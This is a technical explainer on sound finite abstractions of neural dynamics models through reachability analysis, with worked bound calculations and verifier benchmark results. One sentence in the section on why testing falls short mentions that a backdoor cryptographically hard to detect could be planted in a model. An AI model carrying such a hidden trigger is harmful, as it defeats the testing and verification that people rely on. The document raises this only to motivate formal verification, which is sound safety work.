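# Sound finite abstractions of neural dynamics models built with reachability analysis

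## What a finite abstraction of a learned dynamics model is

A dynamics model takes a system's current state, meaning the numbers that describe it now (for a pendulum, an angle and an angular speed), and predicts the state one time step later. Engineers long wrote such models by hand from the laws of mechanics. A neural dynamics model instead uses a trained network f to compute x′ = f(x), where x is the current state and x′ the next state. If a person or a controller steers the system, the network also takes the control input u, and x′ = f(x, u). Some networks give the state's rate of change instead. Feeding each prediction back in as the new current state produces a run x₀, x₁, x₂, … of any length.

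In *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models* (2024), Yang, Mo and colleagues trained networks of this kind on recorded handwriting movements. They confined each network to a "working zone", the box between the smallest and largest values in its data, because they assumed the model applies only there.

A finite abstraction is a graph used to prove claims about a network's runs, for instance that a pendulum starting near upright never falls. Every run of the network follows some path in the graph, so whatever holds for all the paths also holds for all the runs. Because the graph is finite, a computer can search it exhaustively.

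### Why testing is not enough

The obvious alternative is to test the model by running it from many starting states. Tests find faults with little effort, but they cannot prove that there are none. Even a small box contains infinitely many states, and testing covers only finitely many. Without further information about the model, its behavior at the tested states does not determine its behavior between them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a worse case, in which someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger.

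Statistical guarantees for an abstraction built from sampled moves can be weak. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a simple vehicle that has three state variables. It divides the state space into 1,000 equal blocks, draws 10,000 random states, and lists the block each one starts in and the block it moves to. With the paper's illustrative figures, a standard bound gives 95% confidence that the moves missing from the list have a total probability below 0.1. The list should therefore contain every move with a probability of at least 0.1. But each block holds only a thousandth of the states, so no move has a probability above 0.001, and the bound doesn't guarantee that any particular move is on the list. Unseen moves could still start from almost a tenth of the state space. By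 the same formula, lowering the bound to 0.001 would take at least 85 million samples.

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, explains that sound abstractions are hard to build for a system with unknown equations because the usual construction needs a bound on how quickly neighbouring states can drift apart, and that bound typically comes from the derivatives of the dynamics. A trained network is easier in this respect because its weights, and therefore f, are known, even though people cannot interpret the weights. A network verifier, a program that bounds a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs at once, can work from them directly.

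### Cells, enclosures and edges

The construction starts by dividing a bounded domain X, such as the working zone, into finitely many non-overlapping cells, usually boxes.

The successor set of a cell C is the exact set of next states that the network gives for the states of C:

f(C) = { f(x) : x in C }

If the model has a control input, the successor set f(C) contains f(x, u) for every x in C and every permitted u. Successor sets of real networks have complicated shapes, so in practice the abstraction uses an enclosure E(C), a simple set, usually a box, that provably contains f(C). The verifier computes E(C) by propagating bounds on the cell through the network's layers.

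The graph has one node per cell, and an edge from C to D wherever E(C) intersects D. Most nodes have several outgoing edges, because the network generally maps the states in one cell to several others. The graph is therefore non-deterministic even though the network is deterministic. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (2025) points this out for deterministic systems in general.

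Some enclosures will extend beyond the domain X. The graph therefore has one extra node, "out", for everything outside X, and an edge to it from every cell whose enclosure crosses the border. The only edge from "out" leads back to itself, so the analysis does not track a run after it leaves X. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, use the same device for noisy systems, with one extra region for everything unsafe. Yang and colleagues have no such node. They compare each enclosure only with the cells of the working zone, so their graph does not record predictions outside it.

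### Soundness and its proof

An abstraction is sound if every run of the network follows some path of the graph. Runs can be infinitely long, but soundness can be checked one step at a time. Let q(x) be the node whose cell contains x, or "out" if x lies outside the domain. The graph simulates the network if, for every state x in the domain, there is an edge from q(x) to q(f(x)). Computer scientists call the pairing of states with nodes a simulation relation.

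The construction above always satisfies this condition. For any x in a cell C, the next state f(x) lies in f(C), and so in the enclosure E(C). If f(x) is in a cell D, then E(C) and D both contain f(x), so the edge rule gives an edge from C to D; if f(x) is outside the domain, the rule gives an edge from C to "out". With a control input, the same argument holds for each permitted u. Applying it at every step of a run x₀, x₁, x₂, … shows that q(x₀), q(x₁), q(x₂), … is a path until the run leaves the domain. After that, the path stays at "out".

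A safety property, which requires that no run ever reaches a bad state, can be checked on the graph. A node counts as bad if its cell contains at least one bad state, and the "out" node also counts as bad. The starting nodes are those whose cells contain a possible initial state. If a search finds no path from a starting node to a bad node, then no run of the network reaches a bad state or leaves the domain, because the path of any such run would arrive at a bad node at the same step. The search visits each node at most once, but its result covers infinitely many starting states and any number of steps.

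The argument extends beyond safety. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) proves the corresponding theorem for linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the system reaches the goal, and avoids the obstacle until then". The argument does not extend to claims that a run with a given property exists, because the graph may contain a path to the goal that the network never follows. Proving that a run reaches the goal requires stronger edges, where every state in the source cell provably moves to the target cell.

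Peper and colleagues, who use "conservative" to mean "sound", list four mistakes through which inexperienced model-builders tend to lose soundness: leaving part of the state space without a cell, missing transitions, deleting inconvenient edges without proving this is harmless, and translating the property incorrectly from states to nodes. Each mistake invalidates a step in the proof above.

### Spurious transitions and spurious paths

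Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A graph with an edge from every node to every node, including itself, is sound for any network, but it can be used to prove almost nothing. The hard part is excluding edges and paths that don't correspond to anything the network does.

A transition from cell C to cell D is spurious if the enclosure computed for C intersects D but the successor set f(C) does not. For example, suppose the successors of a cell's states form the diagonal of a square two cells wide and two cells high. The tightest box around the diagonal is the whole square, which intersects all four cells, but the diagonal passes through only two of them. Half of the transitions are therefore spurious even with the tightest box.

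A spurious path is one that no single run follows, even though every edge on it may be real. Take the map f(x) = x + 0.5 on cells of width 1, and let A be the cell from 0 up to but not including 1. A has a real edge to itself, because 0.2 moves to 0.7, and a real edge to the next cell, because 0.7 moves to 1.2. Two steps add 1 to x, so no run is still in A after two steps, but the graph has a path that follows the self-loop forever. The true claim that every run eventually leaves A therefore cannot be proved on this graph. Peper and colleagues attribute this problem to the graph's lack of memory. A single node represents both states that are about to leave the cell and states that will stay one more step. Halving the cells fixes this example because each half then moves exactly onto the next, but it doubles the number of nodes.

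Given a suspicious path C₀, C₁, …, one can test it by following it with sets. Start with R₀ = C₀, and at each step keep only the part of the next cell that the surviving states can reach:

Rₖ = Cₖ ∩ f(Rₖ₋₁)

If some Rₖ is empty, the path is spurious. Peper and colleagues use this check to decide where to split cells. If the check uses an enclosure of f(Rₖ₋₁) instead of the exact set, an empty Rₖ still proves the path spurious, but the path may be spurious even if no Rₖ is empty.

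Spurious paths in the graph can prevent a true claim from being proved, but they never allow a false one to be proved. So when the search finds a path to a bad node, the result for the network is "unknown" until someone either finds a real run that corresponds to the path or shows that the path is spurious.

### From programs to physical systems to networks

The idea comes from the verification of software and circuits, where systems have finitely many states, but too many to enumerate. Abstract interpretation, which Cousot and Cousot introduced in 1977, replaces a program's exact behaviour with a coarser description that covers it. Such an analysis can report violations that occur in no execution, which *Abstract Interpretation*, an overview from the École normale supérieure in Paris, calls "false alarms". Their counterparts in a graph are spurious paths to bad nodes. In *Model Checking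 and Abstraction*, Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994) built an abstract model of a program without constructing the full one, and used it to verify properties of the program. Their examples included a pipelined arithmetic circuit.

Applying abstraction to physical systems meant handling continuous state. *Discrete abstractions of hybrid systems* (Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, 2000) studied systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches. It showed that for certain classes of these systems, a purely discrete model preserves every property that temporal logic can express, but each class tightly restricts either the continuous or the discrete part. For other systems, researchers usually use the one-directional relation described above, in which every run has a path but some paths may have no run. Control engineers then developed tools that compute such graphs from a system's equations.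 Peper and colleagues describe one of them, SCOTS, which moves the centre of each cell forward and puts a box around the result, large enough to contain every point the rest of the cell could reach.

Abstracting a learned model still required a way to enclose the network's outputs. Verifiers that do this were developed from about 2018, mostly to prove that small changes to an input do not alter a classifier's answer. Yang and colleagues use such a verifier in the step that computes edges, and name several that would work. These verifiers are often based on abstract interpretation. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) lists DeepPoly and CROWN, two widely used methods, as applications of abstract interpretation to neural networks. Its soundness condition for a single network operation has the same form as the one for a cell, requiring the computed set to contain everything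 the exact operation can produce.

### The link to provable safety

AI safety researchers also want dynamics models that a computer can check. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that high-stakes AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee, which a verifier derives from a safety specification and a world model. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. They rank world models by the safety each kind would give, from Level 0 (no model at all) to Level 5. Neural dynamics models are usually trained black-box simulators, which are at Level 1. Level 4 requires models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws, where "sound abstraction" is defined by a probabilistic condition similar to the simulation condition above.

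A finite abstraction of a neural dynamics model applies that relation at a lower level, between a graph and a Level 1 network. It gives the verifier a finite object to search, but the network stays at Level 1. The guarantee covers the network, not the world that supplied its training data. Dalrymple and colleagues account for this difference with a per-step error probability. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 100, this bound is about 90%.

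Later work has the same aim but is more cautious about how soon it can be achieved. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists formal verification among its priorities, but states that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should build a symbolic abstraction alongside the predictive model as they learn, so that they always have something to verify. Yu's survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), states that accuracy is no substitute for verification, because errors in the learned dynamics can propagate into unsafe decisions.

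The British research agency ARIA funds a programme, Safeguarded AI, that grew out of the same proposals. In May 2026 its director, Ammann, set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. Frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, and £18 million originally meant for fine-tuning models would go to tools for formal modelling and proof. The tools must be able to express neural networks. For the hardest cases, physical systems under neural control whose state spaces Ammann considers too large for older techniques, the plan favours neural certificates over finite graphs. These are trained functions whose existence implies the property being verified, and they take much less computation to check than to find.

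With ten divisions per variable, a finite abstraction has 1,000 cells for three state variables and ten billion for ten. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) presents certificates as a way to avoid building the graph, which might also avoid this exponential growth. Laurenti and Lahijanian are less hopeful, at least for noisy systems, because proving that a trained certificate is valid also takes effort that grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

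## A one-variable network by hand: computing single transitions

A network with one state variable and two hidden neurons is small enough to work out on paper:

f(x) = 1.2 ReLU(x) − 2.4 ReLU(x − 0.5)

ReLU(z), a common activation function, equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron is "on" at a state if its input z is positive there, and "off" otherwise. Write p for the neuron ReLU(x) and q for the neuron ReLU(x − 0.5), so that f = 1.2p − 2.4q. Between 0 and 1, p always equals x, while q stays at 0 until x reaches 0.5. The network therefore has two straight pieces:

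f(x) = 1.2x for x from 0 to 0.5

f(x) = 1.2 − 1.2x for x from 0.5 to 1

The graph of f is a tent with its peak at f(0.5) = 0.6. We cut the domain [0, 1] into three cells, L = [0, 1/3), M = [1/3, 2/3) and R = [2/3, 1]. The successor sets are f(L) = [0, 0.4), f(M) = [0.4, 0.6] and f(R) = [0, 0.4]. A perfect abstraction would have five edges: L to L, L to M, M to M, R to L and R to M.

The methods below use only the weights, because nobody can read the pieces off a larger network. The middle cell M is the interesting one because q switches on inside it. Verifiers work with closed boxes, so the calculations use [1/3, 2/3] for M. Including the extra endpoint can only enlarge the enclosure, so the result stays sound.

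### Interval propagation

The simplest method carries a lower and an upper limit through the network, one operation at a time.

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| p = ReLU(x) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1.2p | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| x − 0.5 | −1/6 | 1/6 |
| q = ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1/6 |
| −2.4q | −0.4 | 0 |
| f(x) = 1.2p − 2.4q | 0 | 0.8 |

The enclosure [0, 0.8] meets all three cells, so M gets three edges, but only the edge from M to itself corresponds to a real transition. The lower limit of 0 combines the smallest value of 1.2p, which occurs at x = 1/3, with the smallest value of −2.4q, which occurs at x = 2/3, even though no single state has both. This happens because interval propagation tracks a range for each neuron but ignores that p and q depend on the same x.

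### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps that record by bounding each neuron with linear functions of x. On M, the input of q, z = x − 0.5, runs from −1/6 to 1/6. A straight line through the two ends of the ReLU graph lies above it, and any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies below it:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 1/12

Since q enters f with a negative weight, its upper line gives the lower bound on f:

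f(x) ≥ 1.2x − 2.4(0.5(x − 0.5) + 1/12) = 1.2x − 1.2x + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4

The x terms cancel, which is exactly what interval propagation could not do. The lower line of q gives the upper bound:

f(x) ≤ 1.2x − 2.4α(x − 0.5) = (1.2 − 2.4α)x + 1.2α

With α = 0 the right-hand side is 1.2x, whose largest value on M is 0.8, at x = 2/3. With α = 1 it is 1.2 − 1.2x, which also peaks at 0.8, at x = 1/3. Either choice gives the enclosure [0.4, 0.8]. This removes the false edge to L, but 0.8 lies in R, so the false edge to R remains. Intersecting the two results does not help, because both have the upper bound 0.8.

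### Choosing the slope

With α = 0.5, the coefficient of x is zero and the bound is f(x) ≤ 0.6. The enclosure is now [0.4, 0.6], which is the exact successor set.

A computer can find this slope by gradient descent. The largest value of the upper bound over M is 0.8 − 0.4α for α up to 0.5 and 0.4 + 0.4α beyond it, so it is lowest at α = 0.5. Starting from α = 0 with a step size of 0.5, the first step gives α = 0.2 and a bound of 0.72, and the second gives α = 0.4 and a bound of 0.64. This is below 2/3, where R begins, so the false edge disappears before the search reaches the best slope. Every slope strictly between 1/3 and 2/3 removes it. Stopping early is safe because the bound is valid for every α between 0 and 1.

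### Splitting the neuron

The alternative is to treat the two states of q separately.

If q is off, x lies in [1/3, 0.5] and f(x) = 1.2x, which runs from 0.4 to 0.6.

If q is on, x lies in [0.5, 2/3] and f(x) = 1.2 − 1.2x, which runs from 0.6 down to 0.4.

Together the two cases give [0.4, 0.6] again. Splitting does not rely on favorable slopes, but it doubles the work, and a network with more undecided neurons may need further splits inside each case.

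### The other two cells

On L, the input of q runs from −0.5 to −1/6, so q is off throughout. Every method gives 1.2 × [0, 1/3] = [0, 0.4].

The input of q runs from 1/6 to 1/2 on R, so q is always on. Interval propagation gives 1.2 × [2/3, 1] = [0.8, 1.2] for the p term and −2.4 × [1/6, 1/2] = [−1.2, −0.4] for the q term, which sum to [−0.4, 0.8]. Linear bounds replace q by exactly x − 0.5, so f(x) = 1.2 − 1.2x, which has the range [0, 0.4] on R.

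| Cell | Interval propagation | Linear bounds, α = 0 or 1 | Linear bounds with α = 0.5, or splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | [0, 0.4] | [0, 0.4] | [0, 0.4] |
| M | [0, 0.8] | [0.4, 0.8] | [0.4, 0.6] |
| R | [−0.4, 0.8] | [0, 0.4] | [0, 0.4] |

These are the resulting edges:

| From | Interval propagation | Linear bounds, α = 0 or 1 | Linear bounds with α = 0.5, or splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | L, M | L, M | L, M |
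| M | L, M, R | M, R | M |
| R | L, M, R, out | L, M | L, M |
| Spurious edges | 4 of 9 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

The differences between the graphs affect what one can prove. With interval propagation, the graph has a path from M to R to "out", so one cannot even prove that runs stay between 0 and 1. Linear bounds with slope 0 or 1 are enough to prove this. Only the tightest graph shows that M is an invariant set, meaning a run that enters the middle third never leaves it.

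### From two neurons to many layers

A neuron is undecided on a cell if its computed input range [l, u] contains both negative and positive numbers. Over such a range the ReLU graph lies inside a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The top edge of the triangle is the line

u(z − l) / (u − l)

and the two lower edges are 0 and z. A linear program can use both lower edges at once, and on M this gives the exact upper limit of 0.6. Solving a linear program for every bound is slow, however, so linear bound propagation settles for a single lower line αz per neuron. A decided neuron needs no triangle, since it equals 0 or z over the whole cell.

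Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how the verifier α,β-CROWN applies these lines in a deep network. It starts at the output, which is a linear function of the last hidden layer. For a lower bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient by its lower line, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient by its upper line. The result is linear in the inputs of that layer, and therefore in the outputs of the layer before. Repeating the substitution backward through the network leads to a bound in terms of the state alone:

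f(x) ≥ a·x + b for every x in the cell

The right-hand side is smallest on a box when each variable is at its lower end if its coefficient in a is positive and at its upper end if the coefficient is negative. The upper bound works the same way with the lines exchanged. This is the CROWN method, and the calculation for M is a case of it with one hidden layer. A box enclosure for a model with n state variables needs 2n such bounds.

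The triangles require input ranges for every hidden neuron. We find these ranges by treating each neuron in turn as an output and running the same procedure on the layers below it. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. The input ranges are exact in the hand example, because only one linear step separates them from x, but in deeper networks they are themselves overestimates. A range that is too wide makes the triangle larger and can make a neuron look undecided when it is on or off for the whole cell.

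If every neuron is decided, each substitution is an equality, so the final linear function equals the network on that cell. Its minimum and maximum on a box are therefore exactly those of the network, as they were for L and R. With several state variables, these bounds give the tightest box around the successor set. One of the case studies cuts its cells along activation regions so that the bounds are exact everywhere.

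An undecided neuron does not always loosen the bounds, as M showed, but sometimes no choice of slopes can make the result exact. For example, ReLU(z) − ReLU(z) is always 0. For z between −1 and 1, using the upper line for the first copy and a lower line of slope α for the second gives an upper limit of 0.5 + |0.5 − α|, which is at least 0.5. By symmetry, the lower limit is at most −0.5. Splitting on the sign of z gives exactly 0 in both cases.

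Other activation functions need their own pairs of lines. α,β-CROWN has pairs for many functions, including tanh, the sigmoid, sines and products, which is useful when a model combines a network with known physics. Finding a new pair takes expert work because the pair must be valid for every possible input range. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* automates the search. A language model proposes a rule for the lines, and a solver either proves the rule sound or returns a counterexample for the next attempt. Its worked example is HardSigmoid, a piecewise-linear sigmoid for which the literature had no generally sound rule of this type.

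### Complete verifiers

A complete verifier settles every query if it has enough time. It usually uses branch and bound. It first computes bounds with a fast method and stops if they prove the claim. Otherwise, it splits the problem into smaller ones and bounds each of them.

It can split neurons, as in the two cases for M, or cut the input box. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) describes input splitting as the better choice for networks with few inputs, and neuron splitting as often more efficient for those with many. Input splitting therefore suits dynamics models with a handful of state variables. The simplest rule cuts the longest side of the box. α,β-CROWN also has a rule that multiplies each side's length by the size of its coefficient in the current linear bound, and cuts the side with the largest product. On M, one cut at 0.5 decides q in both halves and makes the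 linear bounds exact.

Mixed-integer programming leaves the splitting to a general-purpose solver. For each undecided neuron with input z and output y, it adds a variable δ that may only be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

Setting δ = 0 forces y = 0 and z ≤ 0, so the neuron is off, while δ = 1 forces y = z and z ≥ 0, so it is on. If δ may also take values between 0 and 1, the constraints describe exactly the triangle.

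Exact set-based methods pass whole sets through the layers. When a set crosses a neuron's switching point, they split it in two and continue with both parts. The tools nnenum and NNV do this with "star sets", which store a polytope together with a linear map. For M, they would end with two pieces, one for each side of the tent. Zonotopes, sets built from a centre and shared linear terms, avoid the splitting but give somewhat looser bounds.

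All these methods can take exponentially long, because networks can encode hard logic problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark that translates 3-SAT formulas into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "x or not y or z", that must all be true together. Deciding whether such a formula has a solution is the standard example of an NP-hard problem, and no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. The translation needs only one hidden layer, with c + 2v neurons for c clauses and v variables.

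Such a network takes inputs in [0, 1], with 0 for false and 1 for true. For the clause above, the neuron ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c) equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The output y₁ is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, one for each clause, so it reaches 1 only when all clauses hold. The inputs must also be kept at 0 or 1. The tent network from the start of this section is 0 at both of these values and positive between them, so y₂ is defined as the sum of one tent per variable. The formula has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0.

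This question has the same form as asking whether an edge is real, that is, whether any state in a box moves into a given region. A method that always answered it quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly. This result concerns the worst case as networks gain inputs and neurons. With one state variable and one hidden layer of n neurons, the line has at most n + 1 pieces, and it is easy to check them all.

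### One-step reachability in practice

Li and colleagues show how to compute an enclosure with α,β-CROWN in a few dozen lines of Python. Their example is a model of the form

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.1 · NN(xₜ)

where NN has two hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons. The user writes the whole right-hand side as one computation, declares the input and output variables, sets the limits of the cell (here −1 to 1), and asks for bounds. Writing it as one computation is important. Bounding xₜ and the network separately and adding the results would repeat the mistake that interval propagation makes on R.

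By default, the tool keeps splitting the input box to tighten the bounds until 360 seconds have passed, so 1,000 cells could take 100 hours. The tutorial suggests a limit of 30 seconds and 100 rounds. A limit of one round gives the plain CROWN bound with no splitting. The tool can also return the linear functions it uses to compute the bounds. These describe a slanted enclosure, which can exclude cells that a box would overlap.

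Building an abstraction often doesn't require a tight box. To remove the edge from M to R, we only need to prove that f(x) < 2/3 on M, so a bound of 0.66 works as well as 0.6. α,β-CROWN answers such yes-or-no queries in three stages: it searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries bounds without splitting, and only then starts branch and bound. A counterexample here is a state in M that moves to R, so finding one proves that the edge is real and ends the check. If time runs out, the edge stays in the graph.

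### Many cheap bounds or fewer complete queries

Building the graph repeats the query for every cell, so the method and the cell size should be chosen together. Smaller cells have fewer undecided neurons and smaller triangles. In the hand example, replacing the three cells of width 1/3 with six of width 1/6 cuts M at 0.5, which makes plain linear bounds exact.

Smaller cells help interval propagation much less. To the right of 0.5, a cell of width w has a successor set of length 1.2w, but an interval enclosure of length 1.2w + 2.4w = 3.6w. Both lengths are proportional to w, so the enclosure is three times as long as the successor set at every cell size. With N equal cells, interval propagation leaves about 1.2N spurious edges. Linear bounds leave at most two, because only the cell containing 0.5 can have spurious edges. Interval propagation also needs M cut into seven equal pieces before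 all their enclosures fit inside M, while linear bounds need two.

A bound that takes even less computation uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. Entesari and colleagues compute a sharp constant once and reuse it for every box, so each box needs only one network evaluation. The tent's constant is 1.2. M extends 1/6 to either side of its centre, where f is 0.6, so the enclosure is 0.6 ± 0.2, or [0.4, 0.8]. The linear bound with slope 0 or 1 gives the same enclosure. Adding up the weights while ignoring their signs gives the cruder constant 3.6 and the useless enclosure [0, 1.2].

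In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) measured the trade-off on a simple system with a position and a speed, steered by a neural controller. They bounded its reachable states over several steps with two methods, one using CROWN's linear bounds and the other using semidefinite programming, which is slower but gives tighter bounds. They ran each method with and without splitting the set of starting states.

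| Method | Time in seconds | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds, one piece | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Linear bounds, 16 pieces | 0.263 | 34 |
| Semidefinite programming, one piece | 42.57 | 207 |
| Semidefinite programming, with pieces | 670.26 | 12 |

Sixteen CROWN queries gave bounds about six times as tight as one semidefinite query, in less than a hundredth of the time. The semidefinite method with pieces gave the smallest error but took about 2,500 times as long. A variant that also used CROWN but bounded the controller and the motion separately had an error of 654,556. Ignoring their shared dependence on the state increased the error far more than using a loose relaxation did. The semidefinite method is not a complete verifier, so the experiment compares fast bounds with tighter ones, not with exact answers.

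Cutting cells enlarges the graph, which such timings do not measure. The verifier discards the splits it makes inside a query when the query ends, but each smaller cell stays in the graph as a node. Cutting M in half replaces one node and its self-loop with two nodes and four edges, because each half has transitions to itself and to the other half. With six state variables, halving every side turns each cell into 64. Branch and bound, by contrast, cuts only the boxes that need it, one side at a time.

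Using more cells, with one quickly computed bound each, is therefore a good choice when the model has few state variables, the property needs fine cells anyway, and undecided neurons affect only a small share of the cells. GPUs suit this approach, since Li and colleagues report processing tens of thousands of boxes at once. Complete queries become worthwhile when the model has too many state variables for further cutting to be practical, or when a few remaining edges block the proof. They also help when even the tightest box around the successor set of C overlaps a cell D that the set itself does not meet, because a complete verifier can check this directly and remove the edge from C to D.

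The two approaches combine easily. Fast bounds on all cells give a sound graph, and complete queries can then check the edges on paths to bad nodes. The effect of a remaining edge also depends on the number of steps, because errors grow along paths.

### How well current verifiers do

The annual competition VNN-COMP runs verifiers on common benchmarks, using equal-cost hardware. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition had 11 teams and 13 tools, with 3,373 queries in its main track.

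α,β-CROWN won in 2026 with 3,164 correct answers, about 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and it had no answers marked as incorrect. PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, was third and NeuralSAT fourth.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows what linear bounds achieve without splitting. It searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN, optimises the slopes and then stops. It proved 544 properties in the main track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Organisers and participants choose many of the queries to be difficult, so the gap is weak evidence about small cells, where fewer neurons are undecided.

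ACAS Xu, a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons each, is the benchmark closest in size to a small dynamics model. It has 139 true properties and 47 false ones. SuperSimple proved 54 of the true properties, and α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT settled all 186. These queries took from seconds to days when researchers first posed them, and some runs never finished. In 2026 PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds for each of the first 46, all of them true. That is fast for a single hard query, but at one second per cell, a million cells would still take more than eleven days on one machine.

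Reporting a false claim as proved is dangerous for an abstraction because it deletes a real edge, while reporting a true claim as violated only leaves a spurious one. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one. Ladner and colleagues count 94 errors for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN, but these totals include missing or invalid counterexamples, which would not remove an edge. The SoundnessBench benchmark tests for false claims reported as proved, using counterexamples that ordinary search methods rarely find.

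### Rounding errors

The calculations for the tent use exact real numbers, while computers round after almost every operation. Rounding can make a bound slightly too tight, and then the enclosure no longer provably contains the successor set. The running network is also computed with rounding, and its output can depend on the software version and the order of the additions.

Ladner and colleagues met this problem when checking counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it with an input that counted only because of the tolerance, and both could be marked correct. The 2026 rules check each counterexample without tolerance in one fixed software environment. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the counterexample no longer counts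 against tools that proved the property. The organisers acknowledge that this makes borderline cases reproducible but does not settle them.

A verifier can account for rounding error by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. If a tool has no such guarantee, the user can widen each enclosure by at least a proven bound on the rounding error.

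Outward rounding can also add spurious edges. The exact enclosure of R is [0, 0.4], and its lower end lies on the border of the domain. If rounding lowered this end to −0.0000001, it would create an edge from R to "out", and the proof that runs stay in the domain would fail. Extending the domain and the cell L down to −0.01 solves this, because the network maps every negative state to 0 and the enclosures therefore stay above the new border.

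## The same network over many steps: cell size and horizon

With exact enclosures, the three-cell graph of the tent network has five edges, all real transitions. But the graph also has paths that no run follows, and these can prevent a proof. Suppose we want to show that runs starting to the left of M eventually reach M. This is false for x = 0, because f(0) = 0, so we cut L in half and ask only about runs that start in the right half. The cells are now L₁ = [0, 1/6), L₂ = [1/6, 1/3), M and R.

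### A real edge that blocks the proof

The successor set of L₂ is [0.2, 0.4). It overlaps both L₂ and M, so L₂ has an edge to itself and an edge to M. The slowest run starts at the left end of the cell:

1/6, 0.2, 0.24, 0.288, 0.3456

The last of these is above 1/3, so every run from L₂ reaches M within four steps. But the graph also contains the path L₂, L₂, L₂, …, which never leaves L₂. A model checker, a program that searches a graph for violations of a property, returns this path as a counterexample to "M is eventually reached".

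As with the map f(x) = x + 0.5, a better verifier cannot remove the self-loop, because it is real. For example, 0.2 moves to 0.24, which is in the same cell. Self-loops do not weaken a safety proof, since a path that stays in its cell reaches no new cell. But they prevent us from proving that something eventually happens, or how soon.

### Cells no wider than one step

Narrower cells remove the loop. To the left of 0.5, the cell [a, a + w) has the successor set [1.2a, 1.2a + 1.2w). It misses the cell only if its lower end is at or beyond the cell's upper end:

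1.2a ≥ a + w, or a ≥ 5w

The leftmost of these cells starts at a = 1/6, so w must be at most 1/30. With 30 equal cells, five lie between 1/6 and 1/3, and all their edges lead to the right. No path can stay among them for more than five steps, so the graph proves that M is reached, but within five steps instead of four. At a width of exactly 1/30, the enclosure of that leftmost cell starts on the cell's upper border, so outward rounding would restore the loop. Cells of width 1/36 avoid this.

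The condition means that the cell must be no wider than 0.2a, the distance the state a moves in one step. With several state variables, every state in the cell has to cross the cell's border in at least one of them. Models with short time steps therefore need very fine cells. If a one-variable model has the form xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.1 · NN(xₜ) and NN stays between −1 and 1, every cell wider than 0.1 keeps its self-loop. No cell size is small enough to remove every self-loop near a fixed point, such as 0 in the tent network, and the self-loop on a cell containing the fixed point is correct.

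Peper and colleagues measured the effect on the "mountain car", a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The property to prove was that the car eventually reaches the top. With 20 divisions for each of the two state variables, 65.7% of the cells had self-loops, and they could prove the property from the graph for only 8.1% of the cells where it holds. With 100 divisions, 3.7% of the cells had self-loops, and they could prove the property for 83.6% of the cells where it holds.

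Splitting cells only where counterexamples appeared worked less well in the tests. Refining the 400 coarse cells into about 6,500 this way took 77 minutes, and the result covered 43.0%. The uniform grid of 10,000 cells took 0.18 seconds to build.

### Deleting a self-loop soundly

The loop can also go without any change to the cells, if we can prove that no run stays in the cell forever. Peper and colleagues do this by repeatedly intersecting a set with a box around its own successors, starting with the whole cell. For L₂ this gives

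[1/6, 1/3), [0.2, 1/3), [0.24, 1/3), [0.288, 1/3), ∅

The fifth set is empty, so every run leaves the cell within four steps and the self-loop can be removed. This idea appeared earlier in controller design, where *Model Based Synthesis of Control Software from System Level Formal Specifications* (2011) treats some self-loops as "eliminable".

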